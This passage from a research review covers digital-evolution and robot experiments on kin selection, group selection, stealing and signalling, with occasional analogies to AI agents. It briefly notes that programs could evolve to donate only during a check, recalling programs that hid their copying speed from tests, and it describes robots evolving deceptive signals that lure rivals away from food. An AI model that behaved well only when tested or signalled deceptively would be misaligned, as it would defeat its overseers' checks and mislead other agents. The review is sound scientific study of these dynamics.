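The harming instruction involved no such compromise. Early in the run, each death slowed about 14 neighbors on average when Avida allowed no differences, compared with 0.27 when it allowed three. When it allowed 100, no neighbors were different enough to harm, so dying had no benefit.

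Avida compared the programs' genomes without error, so the programs did not have to evolve a way to recognize relatives. But it compared whole genomes and did not check specifically for the instruction to help, so a close relative that had lost that instruction still received help.

### How accurately altruists choose whom to help

If cheats survive because overall similarity is an imperfect guide, a more accurate guide should do better. Clune and colleagues tested this by letting several ways of choosing recipients compete in the same population. Programs in this experiment could give away energy, which they otherwise used to run faster. A donor lost 5 units and the recipient gained 50, ten times as much, so Hamilton's rule requires a relatedness of only 0.1.

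Each experiment had 50 populations of 3,600 programs. The programs reproduced sexually, so an offspring could differ a good deal from either parent. Each program could make up to 100 donations. The team again included an instruction that did nothing, as a baseline.

Programs that could donate to a neighboring parent or offspring evolved to attempt it almost 100 times each, though some attempts failed because no suitable neighbor was present. When programs could donate only to random neighbors, they ran the donation instruction less often than the instruction that did nothing, so selection was removing it. As in Vostinar's experiment, living among relatives did not make indiscriminate help worthwhile, probably partly because neighbors also compete for the same cells.

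The team then added other ways of choosing:

| Who could receive a donation | Result |
|---|---|
| A parent or offspring | Beat random donation |
| A program more than 85% similar | Beat donation to parents and offspring |
| A program that had donated at least once | Lost to donation by similarity |
| A program that had donated at least 100 times | Beat donation by similarity |
| A program that had donated as often as the donor | Beat donation by similarity |

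Choosing recipients by similarity worked better than choosing them by parentage because it more accurately identified programs that shared the donor's trait. Of the donations to parents and offspring, 35% went to programs that differed from the donor by more than 15 mutations, so many of these recipients may not have had the trait.

Donating only to other donors should have been more accurate still. Biologists call a trait like this a green beard, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help others who have them. The researchers expected it to win, and Goldsby describes their surprise when it didn't in MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*. The reason was a new kind of cheat. One donation qualified a program for unlimited help, so if every program in a population donates twice, a mutant that donates once saves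 5 units and receives as much as before, and its descendants spread.

Clune and colleagues confirmed this by changing the number of donations needed to qualify to 25, 50 and 100. Each time, programs evolved to donate about that often and hardly more, because selection favored the least generous behavior that still qualified. Donating based on similarity avoided this problem, because if a program donates less than its relatives, its descendants soon qualify for donations only from other programs that donate little.

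Under the last rule in the table, programs donated only to those that had made exactly as many donations as they had, so a mutant that gave less received help only from others that gave equally little. Donations rose close to the maximum and stayed high for thousands of generations. Donors and recipients differed by about 53 mutations on average, in genomes of 100 instructions, so they were not close relatives. Donations also evolved to a high level when the team placed offspring at random in the population. Altruism can therefore survive without family ties or a fixed neighborhood if altruists can reliably identify one another.

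The recognition was reliable because it was hard to fake. Avida ran each new program in a separate test environment to check whether it donated, so a program could not qualify by carrying the instruction in a part of its code that never ran. A program could in principle still have evolved to donate only during the test, like Ofria's programs that hid their copying speed, but high levels of donation persisted.

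An earlier model by Jansen and van Baalen, which Clune and colleagues discuss, had no such protection. Beard color and altruism could change separately, so cheats with the right beard kept appearing and replacing groups of altruists. Some altruism remained in the population as a whole only because new groups formed that cheats had not yet reached.

### Groups that reproduce as a whole

Selection can also support cooperation when some whole groups leave more copies than others. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) describes a classic experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles by choosing groups instead of individuals. After nine rounds, groups averaged 178 beetles in the line he had selected for large size and 20 in the line he had selected for small size. A beetle's interests can conflict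 with its group's, as when it feeds itself by eating other members and leaves the group smaller.

Avida researchers produce a similar kind of selection by dividing the population into areas, each with its own group of programs. Programs copy themselves within their area, but groups can also reproduce. When a group does, Avida clears another area and starts a new group there with genetic material from the parent group. A program's descendants in an area disappear if another group takes it over, however fast the program copied itself.

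Cooperators gain much more when each group descends from a single program. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example with two mixed groups, their overall share rose only from 50% to 50.7% in one generation. Suppose instead that one group descends from a cooperator and the other from a defector. With no cooperators to exploit, the defectors leave only two copies each, while the cooperators leave four, so the cooperators' share rises to 67%. A mutation may later produce a defector among the cooperators, but any new group it founds will consist of defectors and grow slowly.

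Groups of this kind evolved division of labor in a 2012 experiment by Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues, which penalized programs for switching tasks. A program could avoid the penalty by keeping to one task if others in its group did the rest, and larger penalties promoted specialization.

Specialization can involve sacrifice. In animals, most body cells do useful work and die with the body, while egg and sperm cells pass on the genes. In 2014, Goldsby and colleagues studied how this division might arise if useful work damages the genome of the cell doing it. According to a summary in a bibliography from the International Society for Artificial Life, their results suggest that mutations caused by useful work can lead to a split between working and reproducing cells. A cell that does the damaging work gives up its own chance of lasting descendants, but the group's undamaged cells can pass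 on the same trait.

In Goldsby and colleagues' experiment on conflicting pressures, genetically similar programs took on different roles by changing their behavior, without needing different code. Some groups contained one lineage and others several, depending on the settings. In mixed groups, the programs doing the best-rewarded work could have crowded out the rest. Instead, they evolved to limit their own reproduction, which let the other lineages survive. This is the clearest case in these experiments of selection between groups restraining a selfish advantage within them, and it did not require the cooperators to be close relatives.

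The programs' behavior evolved in all these experiments, but the researchers set the group boundaries and the rules for replacing one group with another. Programs could not evolve to leave a group or to copy themselves into another group's area. A company would create similar conditions if it copied or deleted whole teams of AI agents based on each team's results and prevented individual agents from copying themselves.

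Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria gave organisms more control over their groups. In *Toward Open-Ended Fraternal Transitions in Individuality* (2019), they studied how cooperating relatives can unite into a larger individual, much as single cells once gave rise to multicellular life. Their digital cells could keep offspring in the same group or let them start a new one, so the size and growth of groups could evolve. Cells evolved to share resources within their groups, and some destroyed themselves in response to harmful mutations. However, Moreno and Ofria had designed the system so that cells collected resources faster when they coordinated with their group. They had also written the cells' strategies by hand, and only the settings of those strategies could evolve. In later work, the cells ran programs that could evolve, and kin groups again developed shared resources and division of labor.

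### How much the designs made altruism easier

Most of these experiments made altruism easy for mutation to produce. In Clune's experiments, each of a program's 100 instructions had a 0.75% chance of mutating when copied. If a mutation can produce any of roughly 30 instructions, about one offspring in 40 would gain a particular donation instruction, or about 90 in a generation of 3,600. If Avida had not provided that instruction, a program would have needed its own code to find a neighbor, compare the two genomes and transfer energy. The comparison alone could take 100 steps or more, but Avida did it without using any extra steps.

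Clune and colleagues doubted that their most successful rule exists in nature, because one gene would have to change an organism's generosity, its visible marker and its choice of recipients at once. Their experiments therefore don't show how often altruism would evolve from scratch among programs. Comparing them with Zaman's experiments on parasites can't show whether altruism is more common than exploitation either, because Zaman's team also built in the parasites' advantage.

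These experiments are much better evidence about which conditions preserve altruism once it appears. The trait was also easy to lose, since a single mutation could remove the instruction. The resulting cheat no longer risked death or gave away energy. In Vostinar's runs, altruists withstood these cheats when help went mainly to close relatives. When help went to everyone nearby, the share of programs that ran the instruction was no higher than in the controls, where dying helped nobody.

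## Local interaction and scarce resources as conditions for cooperation

The successful altruists in Avida relied on the system to pick out suitable recipients. Mathematical biologists have found that location alone can protect cooperators that help all their neighbors without recognizing any of them, but only under some rules about who replaces whom. More recently, an experiment with self-replicating programs found that stealing stayed limited even when programs met at random, provided that computation used up their energy.

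### How clusters hold off defectors

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May studied the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid instead of in a well-mixed population, where defectors take over. The textbook chapter *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid* describes a version in which each square holds one agent, and squares away from the edge have eight neighbors. Each agent plays against its neighbors, then adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbors.

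Suppose that helping a neighbor costs 1 and gives the neighbor 5. A cooperator surrounded by cooperators then scores 8 × 5 − 8 = 32. If a single defector appears in a large field of cooperators, the following happens:

| Round | Defectors | Top score among defectors | Top score among cooperators touching them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 27 |
| 1 | 9 | 25 | 27 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 27 |
| 3 | 1 | 40 | 27 |

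The defector scores 40, and all eight neighbors copy it. But the nine defectors now mostly face one another. The four at the corners do best, with 25 each, but each touches a cooperator that scores 27, so they switch back to cooperating. In the next round the remaining four outer defectors do the same. Only the original defector is left, and the cycle starts again, so defection never spreads beyond nine squares.

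With a benefit of 2, the same cluster fails. Cooperators score at most 8, while the corner defectors score 10 and convert their neighbors.

On a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbors and scores 5b − 8c, while the defector facing it has three and scores 3b. The cooperator does better if b is more than four times c. EvoLudo, a set of online tutorials by the mathematician Christoph Hauert, gives an equivalent condition as the rough limit for clusters to survive. Randomness in the copying usually makes this limit stricter, according to the tutorials. A cluster's shape also matters, because defectors can break in at corners and along ragged edges.

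### The number of neighbors

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives a more general condition. In its model, each agent in a network has k neighbors. At every step a random agent dies, and its neighbors compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Selection favors cooperation if b/c > k, where b is the benefit a cooperator gives each neighbor and c is the cost to the cooperator of giving it.

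The reason is that a cooperator competing for an empty place has, on average, one more cooperating neighbor than a defector competing for the same place. Suppose everyone in a network has four neighbors, and a cooperator gives each neighbor 5 points and loses 1 point each time. We can leave out what the last occupant of the empty place gave, since both competitors received the same amount. If two of the cooperator's other three neighbors cooperate and one of the defector's does, the cooperator scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the defector scores 5. If cooperators give only 3 points, the cooperator scores 2 and the defector 3. On a ring, where everyone has only two neighbors, giving 3 points is enough for the cooperator to score higher.

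The rule has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with 1/k in place of relatedness. Cooperation is therefore easier when agents have fewer connections, because each cooperator's success depends more on the few agents it helps.

In this rule, "favors" means that a lone cooperator is more likely to eventually take over the population than a mutation with no effect on fitness. In a population of 100, such a mutation has a 1% chance, so a favored cooperator may still fail nearly every time. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule for cases where the game has only a small effect on fitness and the population is much larger than k.

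The way in which agents replace one another matters as much as the number of neighbors:

| How a place changes hands | When selection favors cooperation |
|---|---|
| A random agent dies and its neighbors compete for the place | b/c > k |
| A random agent keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbor, depending on their fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| A fit agent reproduces and its offspring replaces a random neighbor | Never |

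Under the last rule, the cooperator and defector that compete along the border of a cluster are neighbors. Among their other neighbors, the cooperator has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also gets help from the cooperator it competes with. Both therefore receive the same amount of help, but only the cooperator gives up anything to help others.

Avida usually places offspring by a similar rule. This may partly explain why indiscriminate help did not evolve there, but Avida's programs differed from the model's agents in many other ways.

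Real networks are less regular. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that their rule still worked fairly well when agents had different numbers of neighbors and k was the average, but less well when a few agents had very many. For networks whose links vary in strength, *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces k with an "effective" number of neighbors. An AI agent that could contact thousands of others but mostly worked with three would have a low effective number.

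### When neighbors are also rivals

Relatives that live close together help one another, but they also compete for the same space. In 1992, the mathematician Peter Taylor showed that these two effects can cancel exactly.

Suppose an altruist gives up one copy so that a neighbor can make three more, and the relatedness between neighbors is 0.5. Hamilton's rule counts a gain of 1.5 against a cost of 1, so the trait should spread. But if the neighborhood is already full, the two additional copies must displace two others. If the displaced copies would also have come from neighbors with a relatedness of 0.5, this costs the altruist's kind another 1, and the total is −0.5. A larger benefit doesn't help, because it displaces more relatives. In general, the sum is

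rb − c − r(b − c) = −(1 − r)c

which is below zero unless the neighbors are identical.

*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) suggests that such results might be too pessimistic, since cooperation survives in many grid models. The cancellation depends on help and competition happening over the same distance. It becomes much weaker if some places are empty, so that a successful family can grow without displacing its own members, or if offspring travel far before they compete. It can still be strong in nature. Doebeli and Hauert mention fig wasps, in which intense local competition can prevent cooperation even between close relatives.

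The same could happen to AI agents if a company gave each team a fixed number of processors. If an agent then helped a teammate get copied, the copy would take another teammate's place. If the teams competed for processors instead, that help could make the whole team grow.

### When it pays to do the opposite of one's neighbor

Local interaction can even reduce cooperation, depending on the game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing it costs c, which they share if both shovel, and each gains b from getting home. If b is 3 and c is 2, the payoffs are:

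| | Partner shovels | Partner waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver shovels | 2 | 1 |
| Driver waits | 3 | 0 |

A driver does best to wait if the other shovels and to shovel if the other waits. In a well-mixed population the two strategies therefore coexist, and with these payoffs each makes up half the population. Yeast cells are in a similar situation. Some release an enzyme that digests nearby food. Cells that don't make the enzyme can eat the digested food too, but a cell may still be better off making the enzyme than starving.

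In 2004, Hauert and the biologist Michael Doebeli put the snowdrift game on a grid and found fewer cooperators than in a well-mixed population, except when players gave up very little by cooperating. When they gave up enough, cooperators died out. EvoLudo attributes the difference to the shape of the clusters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survive in compact groups. In the snowdrift game, players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbors, so cooperators grow outward in thin branches, and defectors can exploit them from both sides. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, pointed out that cooperators in such branches might do worse than if they had met partners at random.

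A cluster also protects cooperators less if its benefits spread beyond it. *Non-Local Interaction via Diffusible Resource Prevents Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters* describes a grid model in which individuals affect one another through a substance that spreads, like the yeast enzyme. In this model, cooperators and cheats could not coexist once the substance let them affect individuals beyond their immediate neighbors.

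Decades of such models have not settled how much location helps cooperation in general. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a study of people playing the Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid, reports that the models' predictions differ dramatically depending on details such as the type of network and how strategies spread.

### Programs that pay for computation with energy

In all these models, the modeler decides how payoffs turn into copies. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Kunal Jha and colleagues left this to the programs. They began with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, for the same Z80 processor that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had used. Each pair of programs in that earlier soup ran for 256 steps, but in *Tapes Together Strong* each instruction used one unit of energy.

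In every round, each program received 24 units of energy and was paired with another program. It could save up to 255 units between rounds. The two programs were joined into a loop of 64 bytes, which both could read and change, and each had its own processor. The program with more energy acted more often. If one had 60 units and the other 20, the first had a 75% chance of executing the next instruction. Programs reproduced by writing their own code over their partner's. The smallest replicator the team could write by hand had 11 bytes, so 24 units were enough to make a copy and save some energy.

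The team also added an instruction called STEAL, which took energy from the partner but delivered only 80% of it. The rest disappeared. If copying costs 11 units and the theft is 16, a program's energy changes as follows in one round:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Stealing brings in 12.8 units whatever the partner does, but two thieves gain 19.6 units between them, compared with 26 for two programs that don't steal. If more energy simply meant more copies, thieves would take over a well-mixed population.

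Stealing stayed rare in populations that ran for six million rounds, even when partners met at random and had no memory of earlier meetings. This was true when the amount stolen was fixed, at each of several sizes, and when programs could set it themselves.

Stealing could have been rare even if selection didn't hold it back. STEAL took up two specific bytes, so only about eight of the 16,384 random programs would have contained it by chance at the start, and any mutation to either byte would destroy it. Jha and colleagues therefore ran a test without mutation. They put working replicators into 1% of a random soup and STEAL into an independently chosen 1%. Thieves persisted, but their share always stayed below 20%.

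In another test, the team shortened STEAL to a single byte, which made it much easier for mutation to create and harder to break. They ran 240 well-mixed populations with six sizes of theft and four levels of efficiency. Thieves now made up a larger share, though still a minority on average:

| Energy taken per theft | Average share of thieves |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
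| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

### Why thieves did not take over

One reason is that thieves can run out of energy before they finish copying themselves. Two partners without savings have 48 units between them. Suppose a thief steals 16 units at each of its 11 copying steps. Each step uses one unit and destroys another 3.2, so the copy takes 46.2 units, just under the 48 available. If the thief steals 32 units each time, every step uses up 7.4, and the energy runs out after six steps, leaving the partner a useless mixture of both programs. In the test without mutation, stealing did fall sharply when the size of the theft rose from 16 to 32 units.

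But starvation can't be the whole explanation. In the test with the single-byte instruction, thieves were about as common when they took 64 units as when they took 16. Their average share also stayed between 17% and 21%, whether 25% or 95% of the stolen energy reached them. And a program doesn't have to steal at every step; a single theft would destroy much less energy.

A thief can also lose by having its code overwritten, as happened in one encounter the paper records. A program without STEAL began with 200 units and a thief with 157. The thief stole twice and pulled ahead, 179 units to 165, but between the thefts the other program overwrote the thief's first instruction. When the thief returned to the start of its code, the altered instruction sent it to a command that stopped it. The other program then wrote all 32 of its bytes over the thief.

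The winner in this encounter counts as "cooperative" because Jha and colleagues use the word for any program that doesn't steal while replicating. They stress that it does not mean harmless. Every program in the soup still reproduces by destroying another, which is a worse harm than stealing.

The restraint may not even benefit the partner. In the paper's formal model, a new copy inherits whatever energy remains in the space it takes over. A program that steals 16 units from its partner and then overwrites it gains 12.8 units but leaves its own copy with 16 fewer, a net loss of 3.2. On this reading, the programs evolved not to steal because stealing wastes energy that their offspring would inherit.

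### How the timing of replication reverses the outcome

Stealing can still benefit a program if the extra energy makes it more likely to overwrite the other program. To study this effect separately, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model with 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. The agents meet in random pairs and keep their energy between rounds. In each pair, one agent overwrites the other's strategy, and each agent's chance of doing so is proportional to its energy. Two cooperators gain 2 units of energy each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2.

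The team ran the model with three orders of events and no mutation:

| Order of events | Which type takes over |
|---|---|
| Play, compare energy, overwrite | Defectors |
| Compare energy, play, overwrite | Cooperators |
| Compare energy, overwrite, play | Cooperators |

Suppose a cooperator and a defector meet with 10 units of energy each. If they play first, the cooperator has 8 units and the defector 13.5 when the model compares them, and the defector wins 63% of the time. If the comparison comes first, each wins half the time. The winner's type then occupies both places and gets both the defector's gain and the cooperator's loss, so defecting brings no advantage. Each pair of cooperators gains 4 units per round, while each pair of defectors loses 1, so cooperators tend to have more energy the next time they meet a defector.

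If overwriting comes before the game, every agent plays against its own copy. Relatedness is then at its maximum of 1, so by Hamilton's rule selection favors cooperation whenever the recipient gains more than the cooperator loses.

Mutual defection destroyed energy in all three versions, yet defectors still took over in one of them, so waste is not enough to stop defection. When agents could inherit the order of events along with their strategy, cooperators took over if mutual defection reduced the total energy or left it unchanged. They kept a substantial share of the population even if mutual defection increased the total.

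The model makes the result with the Z80 programs easier to understand, but it doesn't show that those programs evolved a favorable order of events. Jha and colleagues leave open what conditions would lead programs to evolve the order that favors defectors. A company could easily create that order by letting its agents compete, comparing their earnings and then copying the highest earners, because an agent that had just exploited another would have the advantage.

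### What local interaction added

When every program received the same amount of energy, stealing stayed rare both on a grid and in well-mixed populations. Programs on the grid were more alike, and their code had more complex structure. Jha and colleagues suggest that clusters of similar replicators let more intricate copying methods develop.

The difference was greater when the energy supply varied from place to place. Well-mixed populations then stayed simple and had little energy, since a program that received plenty in one round might receive very little in the next. On a grid, efficient replicators first evolved in the rich areas and later spread into the poor ones. This comparison concerned energy and complexity, so it doesn't show that unequal energy made programs in well-mixed populations steal more.

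Local interaction also helped programs work together on a task. In this version, programs got free energy only when their reserves were low, and otherwise had to earn it by adding numbers. Each could solve a problem of its own or a joint problem that used its partner's number too. The rewards formed another Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Partner solves the joint problem | Partner solves its own problem |
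|---|---|---|
| Program solves the joint problem | 144 | 48 |
| Program solves its own problem | 168 | 120 |

Programs evolved to solve mostly the joint problem, and solved it more often on a grid than in a well-mixed population. Stealing increased for a while as the code for the joint problem evolved, then declined. Programs solved the joint problem much less often when they lacked easy access to the partner's number and had to evolve their own way of communicating it.

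Programs solved fewer problems when they received more free energy. In preliminary runs, the team tried supplies of 12 to 64 units per round. Programs starved if the supply was too low and had no need for social behavior if it was too high, so the team chose 24 as the best balance. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it means the main results come from a setting chosen partly because it allowed social behavior to matter.

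### A version in which stealing spread

The team also tested whether the programs' energy affected selection. They added a SHARE instruction, which transferred energy to the partner without loss, and stopped supplying free energy to any program with more than 128 units. A program above this limit could give some energy away, collect its free supply, and benefit if its partner later gave energy back. The programs occupied a grid. In one version, the program with more energy always ran first, and in the other, the order was random.

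When programs ran in random order, they hardly stole at all. Stealing can therefore be rare simply because it brings no advantage in copying, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the main experiment. When the richer program ran first and each theft took 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population and the programs' code became simpler, even though the programs lived on a grid.

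Normally, each instruction counted against the program that ran it. When the team instead counted it against the program whose memory it used, the result reversed. Sharing became dominant, and the code became more complex.

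## Neural-network agents evolving in robots and simulated worlds

The replicators in Tierra, Avida and the Z80 soups did little besides copy themselves, perform calculations, and take or give away resources. AI agents also take in information about their surroundings, choose among actions and send messages that other agents may act on. Neural networks that control robots or simulated animals can do simple versions of all this, and researchers have been evolving them since the early 1990s. In some experiments, robots evolved signals that drew others away from food, and in another, agents evolved to feed their young.

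### How to evolve a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a strength, or weight. In a robot, the sensors set the values of the input neurons. Each connection multiplies the value it receives by its weight and passes the result on. The output neurons add up the results that reach them and set the speed of the wheels. Changing the weights changes the robot's behavior, even if its sensors and wheels stay the same.

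AI developers mostly find a neural network's weights by training, which adjusts them little by little to reduce errors or earn more reward. Neuroevolution finds the weights, and sometimes the layout of the network, by variation and selection. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes the usual procedure for robots, a genetic algorithm. The first robots get random weights, so they move aimlessly. Each later generation inherits recombined and slightly mutated genomes from the best scorers. In one early experiment, most robots could drive around a maze without hitting the walls after fewer than 100 generations.

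The experimenter therefore defines fitness. But when robots share an arena, one robot's behavior affects another's score, so a robot can gain by harming others or lose by helping them.

### Signals that help and signals that mislead

A group in Lausanne, Switzerland, used such robots to study when signals are honest. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), colonies of ten simulated robots searched a three-meter-wide arena for one minute at a time. The arena held a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only from close up. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison.

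Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but attracting other robots to the food was a disadvantage, because only eight could fit around it and they sometimes pushed one another away.

The network had ten input neurons connected directly to three output neurons. Two outputs drove the robot's tracks and the third controlled the light. Robots inherited only the weights of these 30 connections. Each population had 100 colonies and evolved for 500 generations.

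The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were clones or unrelated, and whether the software copied the best 20% of robots or robots from the best 20% of colonies. They ran 20 populations for each combination and compared them with populations of robots whose lights they had disabled.

| | Best robots copied | Best colonies copied |
|---|---|---|
| Colonies of clones | Lights improved foraging | Lights improved foraging |
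| Colonies of unrelated robots | Lights made foraging worse | Lights improved foraging |

In colonies of clones, a robot that guided a colony mate to food raised the score of a genome identical to its own. When the software copied whole colonies, even unrelated robots could improve their own chances of being copied by helping their colony, so their help was cooperative but not altruistic.

Robots evolved two kinds of honest signal when the software copied the best colonies of clones. In 12 of the 20 populations, they lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. The populations that signaled food scored about a third higher than those that signaled poison, but no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal, or only its response, would have done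 worse.

Unrelated robots that competed as individuals instead evolved a tendency to light up far from the food in all 20 populations, and in 17 they still approached blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots switched their lights on at random, and because robots gathered at the food, more blue light shone there. Selection would then have favored robots that approached blue light. After that, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food.

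The paper calls these signals deceptive, which fairly describes their effect, but a network with 30 weights does not represent how another robot will interpret a light. The conditions that produced the signals would also be common for AI agents, since agents from different developers might work in the same place while each is judged on its own results.

### Why the robots never hid the food completely

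Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process generation by generation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again used unrelated robots and copied the best individuals. In one set of runs, they made the robots light up at random half the time. If eight of ten robots have reached the food, about four lights shine there and one elsewhere, so the light reveals where the food is. Robots in these runs evolved to approach light and kept doing so.

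In the other runs, how the robots used their lights could evolve. The information the lights gave about the food's location peaked in generation 16 and then fell sharply for about 30 generations. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up at the food than at the poison.

However, the robots never completely stopped lighting up at the food. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never did so, but 11.2% lit up more than half the time they were there. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food attracted fewer competitors and lost less by it. Selection against lighting up there therefore weakened until it only balanced the mutations that kept bringing the behavior back.

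Mitri and colleagues checked this by cutting mutation and recombination rates to a hundredth of their original values halfway through further runs. Robots at the food then lit up 8% of the time instead of 12%. But the light was as informative as before, because these robots foraged better and more of them stayed at the food.

In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, the same three researchers, Mitri, Floreano and Keller, later varied relatedness in five steps from 0 to 1, with 30 populations at each step. As relatedness rose, the light became a more reliable guide to food and the robots scored higher. When they made robots unable to see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on scores, so the improvement came from the signals. Unrelated robots that could see the light scored lower than those that couldn't.

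### A numerical test of Hamilton's rule

Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping in real animals, but experimenters can set them in robots. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, put eight simulated robots in an arena with eight food items to push to a white wall. When a robot delivered an item, one of its output neurons determined whether the robot kept the reward or split it equally among the other seven.

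Hamilton's rule predicts that sharing should spread only where relatedness is higher than the ratio of cost to benefit. The team tested five ratios at five levels of relatedness, with 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. They set relatedness by mixing clones. For example, a group of seven identical robots and one different robot had a relatedness of about 0.75. Each robot's neural network had 33 inherited weights. In the first generation, these weights were random, and the robots shared about half the items they delivered.

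After 500 generations, sharing had always evolved where relatedness was above the ratio, and robots shared very little where it was below. Where the two were equal, robots shared about half their items on average, but the amount varied widely between populations. These populations served as a neutral control because sharing neither helped nor hurt the spread of a robot's genes, so it changed only by chance, while selection still improved foraging.

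The rule predicted the outcome even though these genomes were more complicated than many versions of the theory assume, so the result adds evidence that the algebra alone doesn't provide. When Waibel and colleagues made single mutations of medium size, more than 40% of them changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on another gene.

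The design still made the rule more likely to hold in two ways. Rewards added up, with no bonus when several robots shared. Robots also helped members of their own group but competed against the whole population to reproduce, which avoided the local competition that can cancel the benefits of helping kin.

### Cooperation with and without relatives

In another Lausanne experiment, described in Floreano and Keller's review, whether robots evolved to cooperate depended partly on whether they could also earn points alone. Groups of ten robots could push small tokens alone or large tokens in teams of at least two. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it, while a large one earned a point for everyone in the group. When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to push them together in all 20 populations. When it held both kinds, unrelated robots always specialized in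 small tokens, and clones mostly pushed large ones.

A large token was harder to move than a small one and earned the agents pushing it no more, so pushing it was a sacrifice only while small tokens were available. An experimenter could get cooperation either by grouping clones or by removing the more rewarding selfish task.

Other robot simulations give similar results for helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory foraged in pairs. Clones evolved high rates of helping, but unrelated partners evolved very low rates in all ten runs, and the best of them helped less often than they would have by accident.

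But relatedness doesn't guarantee cooperation. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes robots that could hunt hares or cooperate to catch stags. The researchers started with hare hunters and paired each robot with a clone of itself, but stag hunting took over in only 4 of 30 runs. In two more, stags made up over three quarters of the catch. Robots with identical genes still have to evolve a way of acting together.

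### Worlds without a score

In all the robot experiments above, researchers decided what counted as success. Larry Yaeger of Apple mostly avoided doing so in Polyworld, a simulated flat world built in the early 1990s. *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes organisms that see a picture of their surroundings and can move, turn, eat, mate and fight. Every action uses energy, which they can replace by eating plants or dead organisms.

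In Polyworld, an organism's genes specify its size and strength, its number of neurons, how densely groups of neurons connect, and how fast the connections change with experience. The organism doesn't inherit its connection weights but learns them during its life. The larger runs had over 300 organisms with up to about 200 neurons each.

Fitness in Polyworld becomes implicit only once a population can sustain itself. Until then, the system may add organisms bred from those that score best on eating, mating, moving, living long and dying with energy left. Some populations never needed this help. Yaeger counted a run as unsuccessful if its population never became self-sustaining.

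The first successful population consisted of "joggers". *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's notes on recordings of the simulations, explains that they always ran straight ahead and always tried to eat and mate, which was enough in a world with plenty of food and partners. Later, "indolent cannibals" stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate them.

The cannibals are weaker evidence for ruthless selection than they seem, because Yaeger found a flaw in the rules. Parents did not have to give their offspring any of their own energy, so each birth added energy to the world. After Yaeger changed this, the behavior appeared only in occasional outbreaks. Such colonies still evolved when Yaeger removed the food that dead organisms left behind, so their main advantage was that they always had mates nearby, and cannibalism was secondary.

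In a world with deadly edges, organisms called "dervishes" evolved to turn rapidly, which kept them from falling off. The level of fighting among them rose and fell in waves, and whole groups tended to adopt similar levels. Yaeger thought this suggested tit-for-tat but did not test the idea. Each organism also had a gene for green coloring, so a harmless one could have evolved to resemble an aggressive one, but Yaeger had not seen this deception occur.

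These observations show that aggression can evolve without a score that rewards it, and that a small change in the energy rules can largely remove it. Because Yaeger kept changing the program, they don't show how often such behavior evolves.

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used more elaborate networks. Their agents have a form of memory and use attention, a method also found in language models, to combine information about nearby agents and simple robots. An agent needs enough energy to reproduce, and its offspring inherits its network weights with small random changes. The researchers don't use a score to select which agents reproduce. Agents can send messages, change the land and program the robots.

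In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began traveling along diagonal strips of land that they had made more productive, with help from robots they had programmed. This rudimentary farming later collapsed. Farming might be altruistic, because improved land feeds whoever passes over it, but it might also benefit the farmer. The agents' actions also became more sensitive to messages from others, but this does not show whether the messages were helpful or misleading.

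Signals can evolve without a score even in robots with simpler controllers. *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* describes simulated robots controlled by evolving equations instead of neural networks. The robots could reproduce only when two of them came close together, and they evolved to communicate. Unlike the Lausanne robots, which competed for food, two of these robots could both gain from meeting.

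### Parents that feed their young

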